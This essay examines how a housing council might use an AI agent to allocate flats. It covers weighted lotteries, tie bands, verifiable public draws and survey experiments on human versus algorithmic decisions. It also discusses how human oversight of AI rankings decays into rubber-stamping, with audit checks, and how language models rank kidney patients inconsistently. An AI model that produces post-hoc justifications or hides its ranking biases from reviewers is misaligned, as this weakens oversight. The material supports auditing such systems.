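Using the agent's scores as the weights can go badly wrong. If the five households scored 83, 82, 82, 82 and 81 out of 100, they would be in the same order as before, with the same one-point gaps. But chances in proportion to those scores would range only from 20.2% to 19.8%, which is practically an equal lottery. To set the weights, we have to know how many times stronger one claim is than another, and therefore what a score of zero would mean, whereas we can rank the claims from the order of the scores alone. Sharadin was replying to critics of Broome who think it almost impossible to calculate the right weights.

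People may accept a weighted lottery without agreeing on the weights. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, modelled fairness as chances in proportion to claims and applied the model to two patients of different ages. They surveyed 301 people repeatedly between 2020 and 2022 and found that 17% favoured equal chances, 63% gave priority to the younger patient and 20% to the older one. Yang and colleagues read this as strong support for lotteries that reflect people's claims. But the percentages don't show how unequal people wanted the chances to be, since someone who would give the younger patient a 55% chance is in the same group as someone who would give 95%. They do show that respondents disagreed about which patient should have the better chance.

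So setting the lottery weights is a policy choice, and the agent shouldn't make it while processing applications. Before anyone knows which households will be in the draw, the council could vote on a few whole numbers, such as two extra tickets for a household whose home is making a child ill. A refused household could then dispute a particular number, as American lung patients can.

### How small a difference should count as a tie

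*Organizations selecting people* (Boyle, 1997), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society, proposed that organisations should treat all candidates who are "not measurably different" as equals. To find out which differences are measurable, the council could have the agent score the same application many times, with changes in wording that shouldn't affect the result.

Suppose these repeated scores have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of two points. When the council compares two households, both scores contain this error, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. If the two claims were equal, a gap of more than about 5.5 points would appear by chance only 5% of the time. By this standard, the council should treat any gap below 5.5 points as a tie.

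That may be too generous. If the council knows nothing else about two households and one scores three points higher, there is about an 86% chance that it really has the stronger claim. That household could fairly object to an even draw, even if the two scores are "not measurably different". On Stone's argument, the draw is justified only if the bad reasons that might lie behind a three-point gap are worse than the loss of some real information. A council that has found its agent to be biased in close cases has a good argument for treating a wide range of scores as tied, while a council with a well-tested agent should use a narrower range.

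Two households can also tie with a third without tying with each other. If scores within five points count as tied, a household on 76 ties with both 80 and 72, but 80 and 72 don't tie. The council could use fixed bands, such as 75 to 80, but then 74.9 and 75.1 would fall in different bands. A better method is to find the score of the household in tenth place, where the flats run out, and put everyone within five points of that score into the draw. Somebody will still miss the draw by a fraction of a point, but they will lose only a chance of a flat.

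Repeated scoring detects only random error. It would have missed the effects of the UK liver score's treatment of cancer and its five-year limit, which would have been the same every time. The council can check whether the ranking depends on the choice of formula by ranking households under each formula it considers defensible. The mother, the couple and the family of five each come first under a respectable principle, and more precise scores can't settle which principle is right. This is a stronger reason to draw lots than a difference in the fifth decimal place, provided the council has tried and failed to agree on a principle and isn't using the lottery to avoid an argument.

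### What onlookers think of lotteries

*Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on the question. Between November 2020 and May 2021, 15,380 people in 14 countries read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid vaccine. Half read that the clinic drew 500 names from a container. The other half read that an independent committee of doctors studied the nurses' medical histories and chose the 500 who they believed would benefit most. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the method they read about was appropriate, without seeing the other method.

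The lottery scored 37.25 on average and the committee 61.19. The committee scored higher in every country, but views of the lottery varied far more.

| Country | Lottery | Expert committee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 62.3 | 69.8 | 7.4 |
| China | 60.5 | 69.5 | 9.0 |
| United States | 49.6 | 63.6 | 14.0 |
| United Kingdom | 34.5 | 65.8 | 31.4 |
| Spain | 28.9 | 61.1 | 32.2 |
| France | 22.2 | 54.0 | 31.7 |
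| Chile | 21.1 | 51.3 | 30.2 |
| All 14 countries | 37.3 | 61.2 | 23.9 |

In India, China and Uganda, the gap was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Indian and Ugandan samples were mostly urban. Ratings also differed by political views, with people on the right rating the lottery 50.0 and people on the left 28.2.

Many people held more extreme views than the averages suggest. In most countries the most common rating of the lottery was close to zero, while in India it was close to 100. Thomas and colleagues compare this with the split that Awad and colleagues found across 20 countries between supporters of no triage and supporters of extensive triage. Awad and colleagues combined representative samples of about 4,000 people in four countries with 7,599 volunteers from 20 countries, so their evidence of polarisation is better for some places than for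 others. A weighted lottery could disappoint people on both sides of this split, because it doesn't treat everyone alike or reliably house the person with the strongest claim.

The experiment is a harsh test of lotteries because the lottery ignored medical histories that apparently let the committee tell which nurses would benefit most. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been smaller if participants had known how hard such judgments are. Participants didn't rate a lottery between nurses when the doctors couldn't tell who would benefit more. Keßler and colleagues came closer to testing this. They compared the choices of 1,998 adults in North America and Europe with a rule that ranks patients by expected length of life and draws lots when they are equal. The choices matched the rule closely, but the rule calls for a lottery only in exact ties.

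Participants in the 14-country experiment were also onlookers judging an imaginary clinic, and none had just lost a vaccine to a colleague. Thomas and colleagues cite one study that asked about being passed over. In this national survey, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a Covid vaccine offered to them later. Refusal was 22% more likely if the first doses had gone out by lottery than if the survey didn't mention a method. It was more likely still if the first doses had gone to particular groups, such as high-risk people in group housing or people in areas with more infections. People may find it easier to lose to chance than to someone whose claim officials rank above their own. Or, with little resentment, people who learned that others were at higher risk may have concluded that they didn't much need the vaccine.

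### Why people reject a coin toss between equal claims

The nurses' experiment built on a series of Dutch experiments, which did test claims that many participants considered equal. In *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), students read about two people critically injured in a car crash, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who had caused it. The hospital had only one intensive-care place. Among students asked to judge the arguments, 59% thought the cases for saving the woman and the man were equally strong. But when other students had to choose what to do, only 17% (10 of 58) would toss a coin.

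In a second experiment, 36% of students (16 of 45) said the coin would be the fairest choice. Thomas and colleagues quote the 36% and the 17% together, but the two figures come from different students answering different questions. When Keren and Teigen repeated the original choice in later experiments, sometimes with small changes, 23% to 31% chose the coin, so 17% is probably a little low.

The wording made a much larger difference. In another experiment with the same two patients, students could save the woman, save the man or choose a third option that the researchers described in one of three ways.

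| Third option | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 30% |
| Use a random device | 67% |
| Give each victim an equal chance | 78% |

All three amount to the same thing, so many people seem to approve of equal chances while disliking the draw that produces them. If the council therefore talked only about "equal chances" and never mentioned a draw, a household that agreed could feel tricked when it later found out that a random number had decided its future. The experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to test this.

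People may dislike drawing lots partly because they believe important decisions need reasons. Keren and Teigen recall a New York judge who was censured after tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. Critics objected to the method rather than the sentence. An AI agent could easily meet this demand for reasons, since a language model can write a persuasive paragraph for either of two equal claimants. But the losing household would then receive an argument that had played no part in the decision.

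Two further results suggest when people are more willing to accept a draw. On a scale from 0 to 10, students gave a coin toss between two middle-aged women an average of 3.0 for acceptability when they saw that case first. Students who had already rated the crash with the young man and the older woman gave it 5.5, apparently because the contrast made them notice that there was no reason to prefer either of the two women. In a kidney case, acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. Stone would recommend a lottery in this situation, and the result suggests that applicants may accept a draw more readily if the council shows them why the ranking can't be trusted. Even the higher ratings were only near the middle of the scale.

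### Pennsylvania's weighted lottery

During the pandemic, Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery for scarce Covid drugs. Thomas and colleagues also describe a lottery covering more than 10,000 people that was used within a 35-hospital system in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland to allocate antibody treatment. A national committee on vaccines had recommended random selection within a priority group when there were too few doses for everyone in it, and thought a weighted lottery could fairly give some groups a better chance.

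The hospitals' realistic alternatives to a lottery were to treat patients in the order they asked or to rely on doctors to refer them. Ethicists cited by Thomas and colleagues say both methods tend to widen existing differences in health. A weighted lottery can counter this tendency by giving people from deprived areas a larger chance of treatment, while still giving everyone else some chance.

The draw also made it easier to measure the drug's effect than a ranking would have. When chance decides who gets a drug, the treated and untreated patients should be similar in other respects, once researchers adjust for any weights in the lottery. A difference in their health is then good evidence of what the drug does. Researchers used a lottery-based allocation of the antibody bamlanivimab to study its effect in older and heavier outpatients. A housing council could use a draw to learn how much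 a flat improves children's health, which would help it choose better criteria for the next round.

None of this shows how the patients who lost the draw felt about it. In the 14-country experiment, agreement with lotteries was higher in the United States than in any other developed country. Thomas and colleagues suggest that Americans may be used to lotteries because they are used in immigration. A British or French council might find less support for them.

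### A draw that claimants can check

Even a well-meant lottery can go wrong. Wasserman recounts that critics challenged the US military draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because the birth dates were clustered in a way that proper mixing would have made extremely unlikely. Nobody seems to have suspected that anyone intended the fault to favour a particular group, or knew that it would. By Saunders's standard those draws could still be fair, because if nobody knows which way a coin is biased, both sides have an equal chance as far as anyone can tell. But a refused household can't see what officials knew, and Saunders himself would generally prefer a fair coin, if only to remove suspicion.

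When an AI agent draws lots, people have no container of names to watch. If the council asks a language model to pick a household at random, nobody can tell afterwards whether it did. An ordinary random-number program solves only part of the problem, because staff could run it again until they liked the result. A household with a 10% chance in each run has a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten runs.

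The solution is to fix everything except the random number in advance, and then take that number from a public source the council doesn't control. For the five households, the procedure could work like this:

1. The council closes the list and gives each household a private reference code. It publishes the codes with their ticket numbers, but no names.
2. It announces which future number it will use, such as the six-digit result of a public lottery next Saturday, and how it will turn that number into a ticket. Here the rule is to divide by ten, take the remainder and add one.
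3. On Saturday the result is 483,726. Dividing by ten leaves a remainder of 6, so ticket 7 wins, and the flat goes to household C.

Anyone can repeat the calculation on paper. If every six-digit result from 000000 to 999999 is equally likely, each of the ten tickets has the same chance of winning. The tickets have to be assigned before the number is known, because someone who already knew it could give the winning ticket to a friend.

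If the council can't publish the list, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one ticket would change the code. After the draw, an auditor could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had altered the list.

A household can check its own tickets against the published weights, but it can't tell whether another code belongs to a real family or whether the agent wrongly kept someone out of the draw. An auditor with access to the names would have to check both. Households should also see their tickets several days before the draw. If household E can show on Thursday that it should have had two tickets, the council can issue an eleventh ticket and announce a new rule for a draw with eleven. If the same mistake comes to light on Sunday, after household C has been told that it has a home, correcting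 it could mean taking that home away.

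## Whether a person, an AI or both should decide

Once the council has its criteria and its rules for close cases, someone has to apply them to forty households. The agent can decide alone. It can screen the applications and let a housing officer choose among the households that pass. Or it can advise, by ranking all forty and giving its reasons, and leave the decision to the officer.

Screening and advising both give a person the final say, but screening can reject households whose applications no person has read. If the agent screens out all but fifteen households and the officer then picks ten, thirty households lose, 25 of them without a person reading their applications. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

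### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, compared all three arrangements. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The descriptions covered who decides, whether the system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and whether it offers four other features:

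- a meaningful explanation of the decision;
- an opt-out, meaning the option of a human evaluation from the start;
- an appeal, in which a person reviews a rejection;
- an independent audit for bias.

A computer set each feature at random, independently of the others. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes people's choices, on average across all combinations of the other features.

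| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A person decides after AI advice, instead of the AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A person decides after AI screening, instead of the AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 0.068 |

Job seekers chose a system in which the AI decided alone 32% of the time, and one in which a person decided after AI advice 60% of the time, an effect of 28.7 percentage points. Putting a person in charge had about the same effect on their choices as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. But these averages combine strong and weak preferences, so they don't show what a majority would choose, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

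Job seekers preferred AI advice to AI screening by only 0.030, and the margin didn't grow when the system made more mistakes. This is surprising, because when the AI screens, no person sees the applications it rejects. Respondents may not have realized this from a single line on a screen, so the small margin is weak evidence that the difference between advice and screening wouldn't matter to the 25 households.

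The bias audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because an individual applicant can't use it. New York City's law on automated hiring relies on such an audit. Employers must also tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but they don't have to provide one.

### Whether people want procedures only to correct mistakes

Thibaut and Walker argue that people value an appeal because it gives them some control over the result. Lind and Tyler argue that people also value it as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues used the error rates to test the first explanation. If people want appeals only because appeals correct mistakes, they should value an appeal more when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%. The value would triple if it were strictly proportional to the number of mistakes.

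In fact it hardly changed. But an experiment can miss a change if its estimates are too imprecise, so Wang and colleagues set an equivalence bound before looking at the data. They would call a change negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
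| Appeal | 0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | 0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

For appeals, this is strong evidence against the simple error-correction account. An appeal was worth 0.150 at the lowest error rate, and within the interval that value grows by at most about 15%. The evidence from the bias audit is much weaker. The audit was worth 0.066 at the lowest error rate, so an increase of 0.032 would raise its value by nearly half and still pass the test. Error rates had a large effect on which systems respondents chose, so respondents weren't simply ignoring them.

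The effect of human involvement was smallest at the highest error rate, where it should have been largest if people valued involvement for correcting errors. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The decline wasn't significant in an alternative statistical model, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people value human involvement less as errors rise. The wording of the descriptions may also have affected the result. Each gave one error rate for the whole system, and respondents could reasonably assume that it already included the person's decisions. In that case, a 30% error rate would mean that the person wasn't catching many mistakes.

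The results are consistent with people valuing procedures as a sign of respect, but don't prove it. Job seekers may have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or suspected that a system offering appeals makes more mistakes than it admits. A 10% risk of wrongful rejection may also be enough to make most people want an appeal.

Nobody in the experiment applied for a job or received a rejection. The appeals were free and instant, and the descriptions didn't mention how carefully anyone would review them. The error rate covered only people the system should have accepted, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people feel when they are correctly rejected.

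On five-point scales, job seekers averaged 3.24 for willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring and 2.85 for belief that these employers have the right to decide this way. About 8% rejected that right but intended to apply anyway, even though job seekers can usually apply elsewhere. Households with nowhere else to go have less choice, so a long waiting list doesn't show that applicants consider the agent legitimate.

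### Wanting a person who can be charmed

Earlier experiments on whether people prefer a human or an AI gave conflicting answers. In one, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for a job at two companies. At one company, an experienced manager would decide using personal judgement, and at the other, an AI would decide using large amounts of data. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial (an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 for the manager to +10 for the AI), but 76.7% wanted the manager to decide. Participants also thought they would have a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

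Applicants who hope to charm the person deciding can't all be right about their chances. If the number of jobs or flats is fixed, a manager or housing officer who responds to charm helps some applicants only by harming others. A household might want a person to decide because it hopes to win over the housing officer, but that isn't a good reason for the council to provide one. A household has a better argument if it wants the officer to notice something important that the form left out.

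Claudy and colleagues then told 369 people that the human decision-maker had demographic preferences, while the AI had none. When those preferences favoured the participants, 63% chose the person, compared with 19% when the preferences counted against them. Among those who didn't know which way the bias would go, 63% chose the AI.

A vaguer suggestion of bias had less effect. In another experiment, participants imagined that people in their profession either respected them or looked down on them. Of those who imagined being looked down on, 41.4% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19.3% of those who imagined being respected, so most people in both groups still wanted a human. Applicants who expect prejudice from officials are probably more open to an AI, but the council shouldn't assume most of them would choose it.

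### When most people chose the algorithm

In a real-money experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), most choices favored an algorithm over a person to redistribute earnings, even without a warning about bias. According to the pair's 2022 working paper, participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. They were then put in pairs, and each chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The algorithm used the answers of 506 people who had said what they considered fair in each situation.

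Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. In another version, the human decision-maker also knew which of two paintings each participant preferred, which made favouritism possible. The share choosing the algorithm barely changed, at 64%. This doesn't contradict the finding by Claudy and colleagues, because people have much less reason to fear discrimination for liking a different painting than for belonging to a race or class that an official dislikes.

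People were less enthusiastic about the algorithm once they saw its decisions. Participants who could choose the decision-maker rated human decisions about a quarter of a point better than the algorithm's on seven-point scales. Whether they got the decision-maker they wanted made no detectable difference.

The penalty was much larger for decisions that didn't follow a consistent principle, such as one that redistributed tokens earned by effort but not those won by a coin toss. Participants rated these decisions 1.38 points less fair. They made up about 12% of the algorithm's decisions and 5% of the human ones. The algorithm was prone to them because it made a separate random draw for each kind of token, with the survey answers as probabilities, so it could follow one group of respondents on luck and a different group on effort.

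Participants were often willing to accept a principle they didn't share, as long as the decision-maker stuck to it. For the council, consistency may matter more than whether a person or an AI decides. If the agent puts damp first in one case and waiting time first in the next, refused households may object even if many residents would have agreed with each decision separately.

### Reactions to bad news

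Knowing which decision-maker people prefer doesn't show how they will react when it turns them down. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) examined such reactions in six experiments with 2,794 people. In one, 421 American adults imagined a dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Those who lost rated an AI 0.53 points fairer than a human manager on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant among those who won. Those who thought the decision-maker fairer were also more willing to accept the decision. As in the Swedish experiments, the outcome mattered far more than who decided. Losing lowered the manager's fairness rating by 2.35 points and the AI's by about 1.5.

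Choi and Chao also tested a real, though trivial, loss. They told 218 students that either an AI or a research assistant had judged their performance on a clicking task unsatisfactory, and that they had to do five more practice rounds. The students considered the AI fairer, apparently because they saw it as unemotional.

In a further experiment, 1,092 people imagined losing the bonus, and some of them first read that AI systems can learn human biases from past decisions. Choi and Chao report that this warning removed the difference between the AI and the manager. However, their analysis compares each group with the average of all three, and the estimates imply that the warning only reduced the AI's lead, from about 0.29 points to 0.16. Part of the AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on people not thinking about its biases. A council could exploit this by not disclosing faults it had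 found in its agent, which might make refused households more willing to accept decisions they had less reason to accept.

*Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how consumers react to decisions about themselves, and the pattern was different. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Choi and Chao suggest that the results differ because applicants in such studies hoped to gain something new, while the employees in their own scenarios risked losing something they had. If so, a family applying for its first council flat may not care much whether a person or an AI refuses it, while a family about to lose its temporary home may react better to an AI's decision.

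The course-topic experiment by Esch and colleagues, where the label "AI" made no difference, also tested whether the label mattered more to students who disliked their topic. For perceived fairness, the evidence was about eleven to one against this. As in the clicking task, the decision was real but little was at stake.

Other differences in design may explain why people chose a person in one experiment and an algorithm in another. The manager in the study by Claudy and colleagues used personal judgement, so applicants could hope to make a good impression. Chugunova and Luhan's human decision-makers were anonymous and saw little more than numbers of tokens, so they could not learn about anyone's circumstances. Their algorithm also used fairness judgements collected for these tasks, which may have sounded more reassuring than "large amounts of data". None of the experiments varied all these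 features together, so these explanations are still guesses.

A housing officer who interviews families is more like the manager, while one who sees only a spreadsheet of scores is more like the anonymous person dividing tokens. The case for human involvement is stronger if the officer can learn something the agent doesn't know.

### When the person only signs the list

People sometimes decide cases without reading them, though the job seekers who preferred a human decision presumably imagined somebody reading their application. ProPublica found that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Spending five minutes on each would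 have taken about two and a half years of full-time work.

*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." According to PBS, Cigna denies using its claims review system to cut costs at patients' expense.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which humans only appear to have control. This can happen even when reviewers are diligent and honest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when people must approve every decision, they start to rubber-stamp them as the volume grows. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

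If an officer approves forty AI rankings without reading the files, refused households are crediting the council with a judgement that nobody made. The council may still be tempted to require only an officer's signature, because people respond to being told that a human decides before they know what the human does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can add to the temptation, because it gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and a signature makes a decision look less automated.

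Decision records can show this. The checks below draw on *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on dividing software work between people and AI.

| What to record | A sign that the officer is only signing |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each file | A few seconds per household, or approvals in large batches |
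| The officer's own judgement before seeing the agent's | It is missing or dated afterwards |
| Changes to the agent's list | There are none, although tests show that the agent makes mistakes |
| Responses to test files with deliberate mistakes | The officer approves them |
| Reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | The same sentence appears in every file |

If an officer changes nothing in a single round, that is only weak evidence that the officer is missing mistakes. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of files and the officer catches half of those mistakes, there is about a 36% chance that the officer will change nothing in forty files. Over 200 files, the chance is below 1%, so an officer who has still changed nothing is almost certainly catching fewer than half of the mistakes.

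But a high number of changes doesn't mean that the review is good. The officer may be correcting mistakes or helping friends. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Sele and Chugunova in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. When the number of flats is fixed, adding one household to the list pushes another off. The record should therefore identify both households and give the reason for the change, so that an auditor can check whether it was justified.

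Recording the officer's judgement first is probably the most useful safeguard, because it shows what the officer thought without the agent's influence. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, then displays the two side by side.

If an officer spends half an hour on each file, forty households take 20 hours, which is feasible, but 4,000 take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one officer's work. A larger council could have officers read every file near the cut-off and a random sample of the clear refusals. If 5% of those refusals were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal, though the officer would still have to recognise the mistake. The council would also need to limit how many files each officer handles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*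 recommends slowing the system down or adding reviewers when the existing reviewers have too much to check.

Officers also need the authority to change the result. If a manager expects the agent's list by noon and questions every change to it, even a careful officer will learn to agree with the agent. A council that can't give its officers enough time and authority should tell households that the agent decides. It could then use the officers' hours to review the cases of people who appeal. The job seekers valued only a human decision and fewer wrongful rejections more than this kind of review.

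## Checking how a language model ranks claimants

Whether the agent decides alone or advises a housing officer, the council needs to know how it ranks households before using it on real ones. The UK's liver score confused patients and doctors, but anyone with the formula could work out how a patient's age affected the result. The council can write criteria into a language model's instructions, but the model has no formula to read, so the council has to test it on invented households to find out how it applies them. These tests should show which facts change the ranking, whether the model gives the same answer when a case is repeated, and what it does when two claims are close.

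### Which facts change the result

The simplest test is to have a model choose between two claimants who differ in only one respect. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine language models this way, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model had to give one kidney to one of two patients, and was told only their ages, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many dependants they had. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in just one of these ways, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. The researchers gave each model every pair 60 times and compared its choices with those of people who had judged the same pairs in an earlier study.

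The models mostly agreed with people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first. But most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with people when the patients differed only in their dependants, but not when age or drinking differed as well. A housing model could favour the family with more children when two homes are equally dry but ignore the number of children when one home is damp, so the council also has to test combinations of facts.

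Dickerson and colleagues did this with eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models chose between every possible pair, as 289 people had already done. Models and people agreed on the two strongest profiles and the two weakest, but often disagreed about the order of the four in between. People generally put age ahead of drinking, though they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were, and Llama 3.3 consistently chose the lighter drinker.

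This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If a housing model treated damp this way, a patch of mould in a bathroom would outrank any number of years on the waiting list. A council might have reasons to adopt such a rule, but it shouldn't end up with one just because of the model it bought.

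### Clear cases and contested ones

A further experiment compared clear cases, in which one patient was better placed in every respect, with cases that had divided people in earlier research. More than 90% of people typically agreed on the clear cases, and the models made the same choices. In several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient that most people had not chosen. The models often decided against a patient with a record of more serious crimes, even if that patient had child dependants or drank less. They also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

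An average score can hide this problem. If a council tests its agent on 40 pairs of households, of which 36 are clear and four are contested, an agent that disagrees with residents only on the four contested pairs still agrees with them on 90% of pairs. The council should therefore report the contested cases separately, especially since losing households are most likely to dispute those.

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. In the original 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% (Llama 3.3) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the models' answers. This comparison is a little unfair, because it compares one model answering 60 times with many people who hold different values. A housing agent whose answers changed from day to day would also break Leventhal's consistency rule. The more serious concern is that an officer who sees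 the same confident answer every time can't tell whether residents would have all agreed or split almost evenly.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin as a way to indicate doubt. People used it fairly evenly across the pairs, while the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A council that plans to draw lots in close cases therefore can't rely on a model to identify them and needs its own rule, such as a band around the score of the household in tenth place.

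### What fine-tuning repaired

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, reduced some of these differences. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested how well the models predicted ten more decisions by each person. Qwen 3 14B improved the most. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7% when people had to choose a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when they could also flip a coin. No model could have reached 100%, because people sometimes gave different answers to similar cases.

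A decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, with 77.6% and 64.4%. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions, so a council could print it and let households trace their own case through it. A decision tree can't read free-text applications, but the council could have a language model extract the facts from them and then use the printed tree to rank the households.

Fine-tuning was less effective at reproducing people's indecision. The original models never flipped the coin. The fine-tuned models often did, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. If a council used such a model to decide which households should enter a lottery, it would draw lots in many cases where residents had a preference between the households, and rank many households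 that residents considered equally deserving.

### When models mostly chose a lottery

A later study by three of the same researchers, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), seems to contradict these results. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Two patients needed the same kidney and were alike except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. In a separate part of the study, the models rated how responsible Patient B was, and the behaviours also included a poor diet. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

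| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is Patient B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is Patient B responsible for the illness? (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is Patient B responsible for not getting the kidney? (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Would it be unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Share who would decide at random | about 29% | 82.6% |

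The models' answers assigned Patient B about as much responsibility as people's did, but mostly did not allocate the kidney on that basis. People gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for models using extended reasoning and 24.7% for the other models. The exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which chose Patient A almost every time, and GPT-5.4 mini, which gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

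What Patient B could have known also affected the models' choices more than people's. Without extended reasoning, the models chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when both patients had known the risks, but only 12.6% when neither could easily have found out. People's answers hardly differed between the two cases.

These models often chose chance, whereas the earlier ones almost never flipped a coin. The wording of the option probably doesn't explain the difference, because Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance".

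They argue that the difference comes from the cases. The patients in the first study could differ in age and dependants, and nothing ruled out a medical effect of drinking, so a model could favour the lighter drinker because the kidney might last longer. In the second study, the doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long, and thought Patient B unlikely to relapse. That left blame as the only reason to prefer Patient A, and it wasn't enough for the models to do so.

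A test with hip replacements gives this explanation weak support. Told that smoking makes infections after surgery more likely, the models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% for kidneys. But most of that increase came from a few models, and it was not statistically significant across all the models.

The models may also explain part of the difference. Llama 3.3 is the only model in both studies, and most of the others in the second study are newer. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the cases.

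A council can run a similar check. Suppose two households are alike except that one lost its last flat after falling behind on the rent. If the agent ranks that household second, the council could add a statement that both households are now equally likely to pay their rent, and run the comparison again. If the ranking becomes a tie, the agent was using the arrears to predict whether the household would pay. If it doesn't, the agent may be treating the arrears as a fault. Neither approach is automatically wrong, since there is no consensus on whether people's past behaviour should count against them, but the council should decide which it wants before it uses the agent to rank households.

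### Counting contradictions

An agent can also contradict itself. Ranking forty households at once is difficult, and a model's answer may depend on the order in which it reads them. A common alternative is to ask it about two households at a time and combine the answers into a ranking. This makes contradictions easy to find. If the agent puts household B ahead of C, C ahead of E, and E ahead of B, it has produced what statisticians call a circular triad, and no ranking can agree with all three answers.

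Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used a measure from 1940 called the coefficient of consistency. It is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible:

*Coefficient of consistency = 1 − (circular triads found ÷ largest possible number of circular triads)*

Suppose an agent compares five households in every possible pair, which takes ten comparisons.

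| Household | Ranked ahead of | Wins | Pairs among the households it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 | 6 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | B | 1 | 0 |

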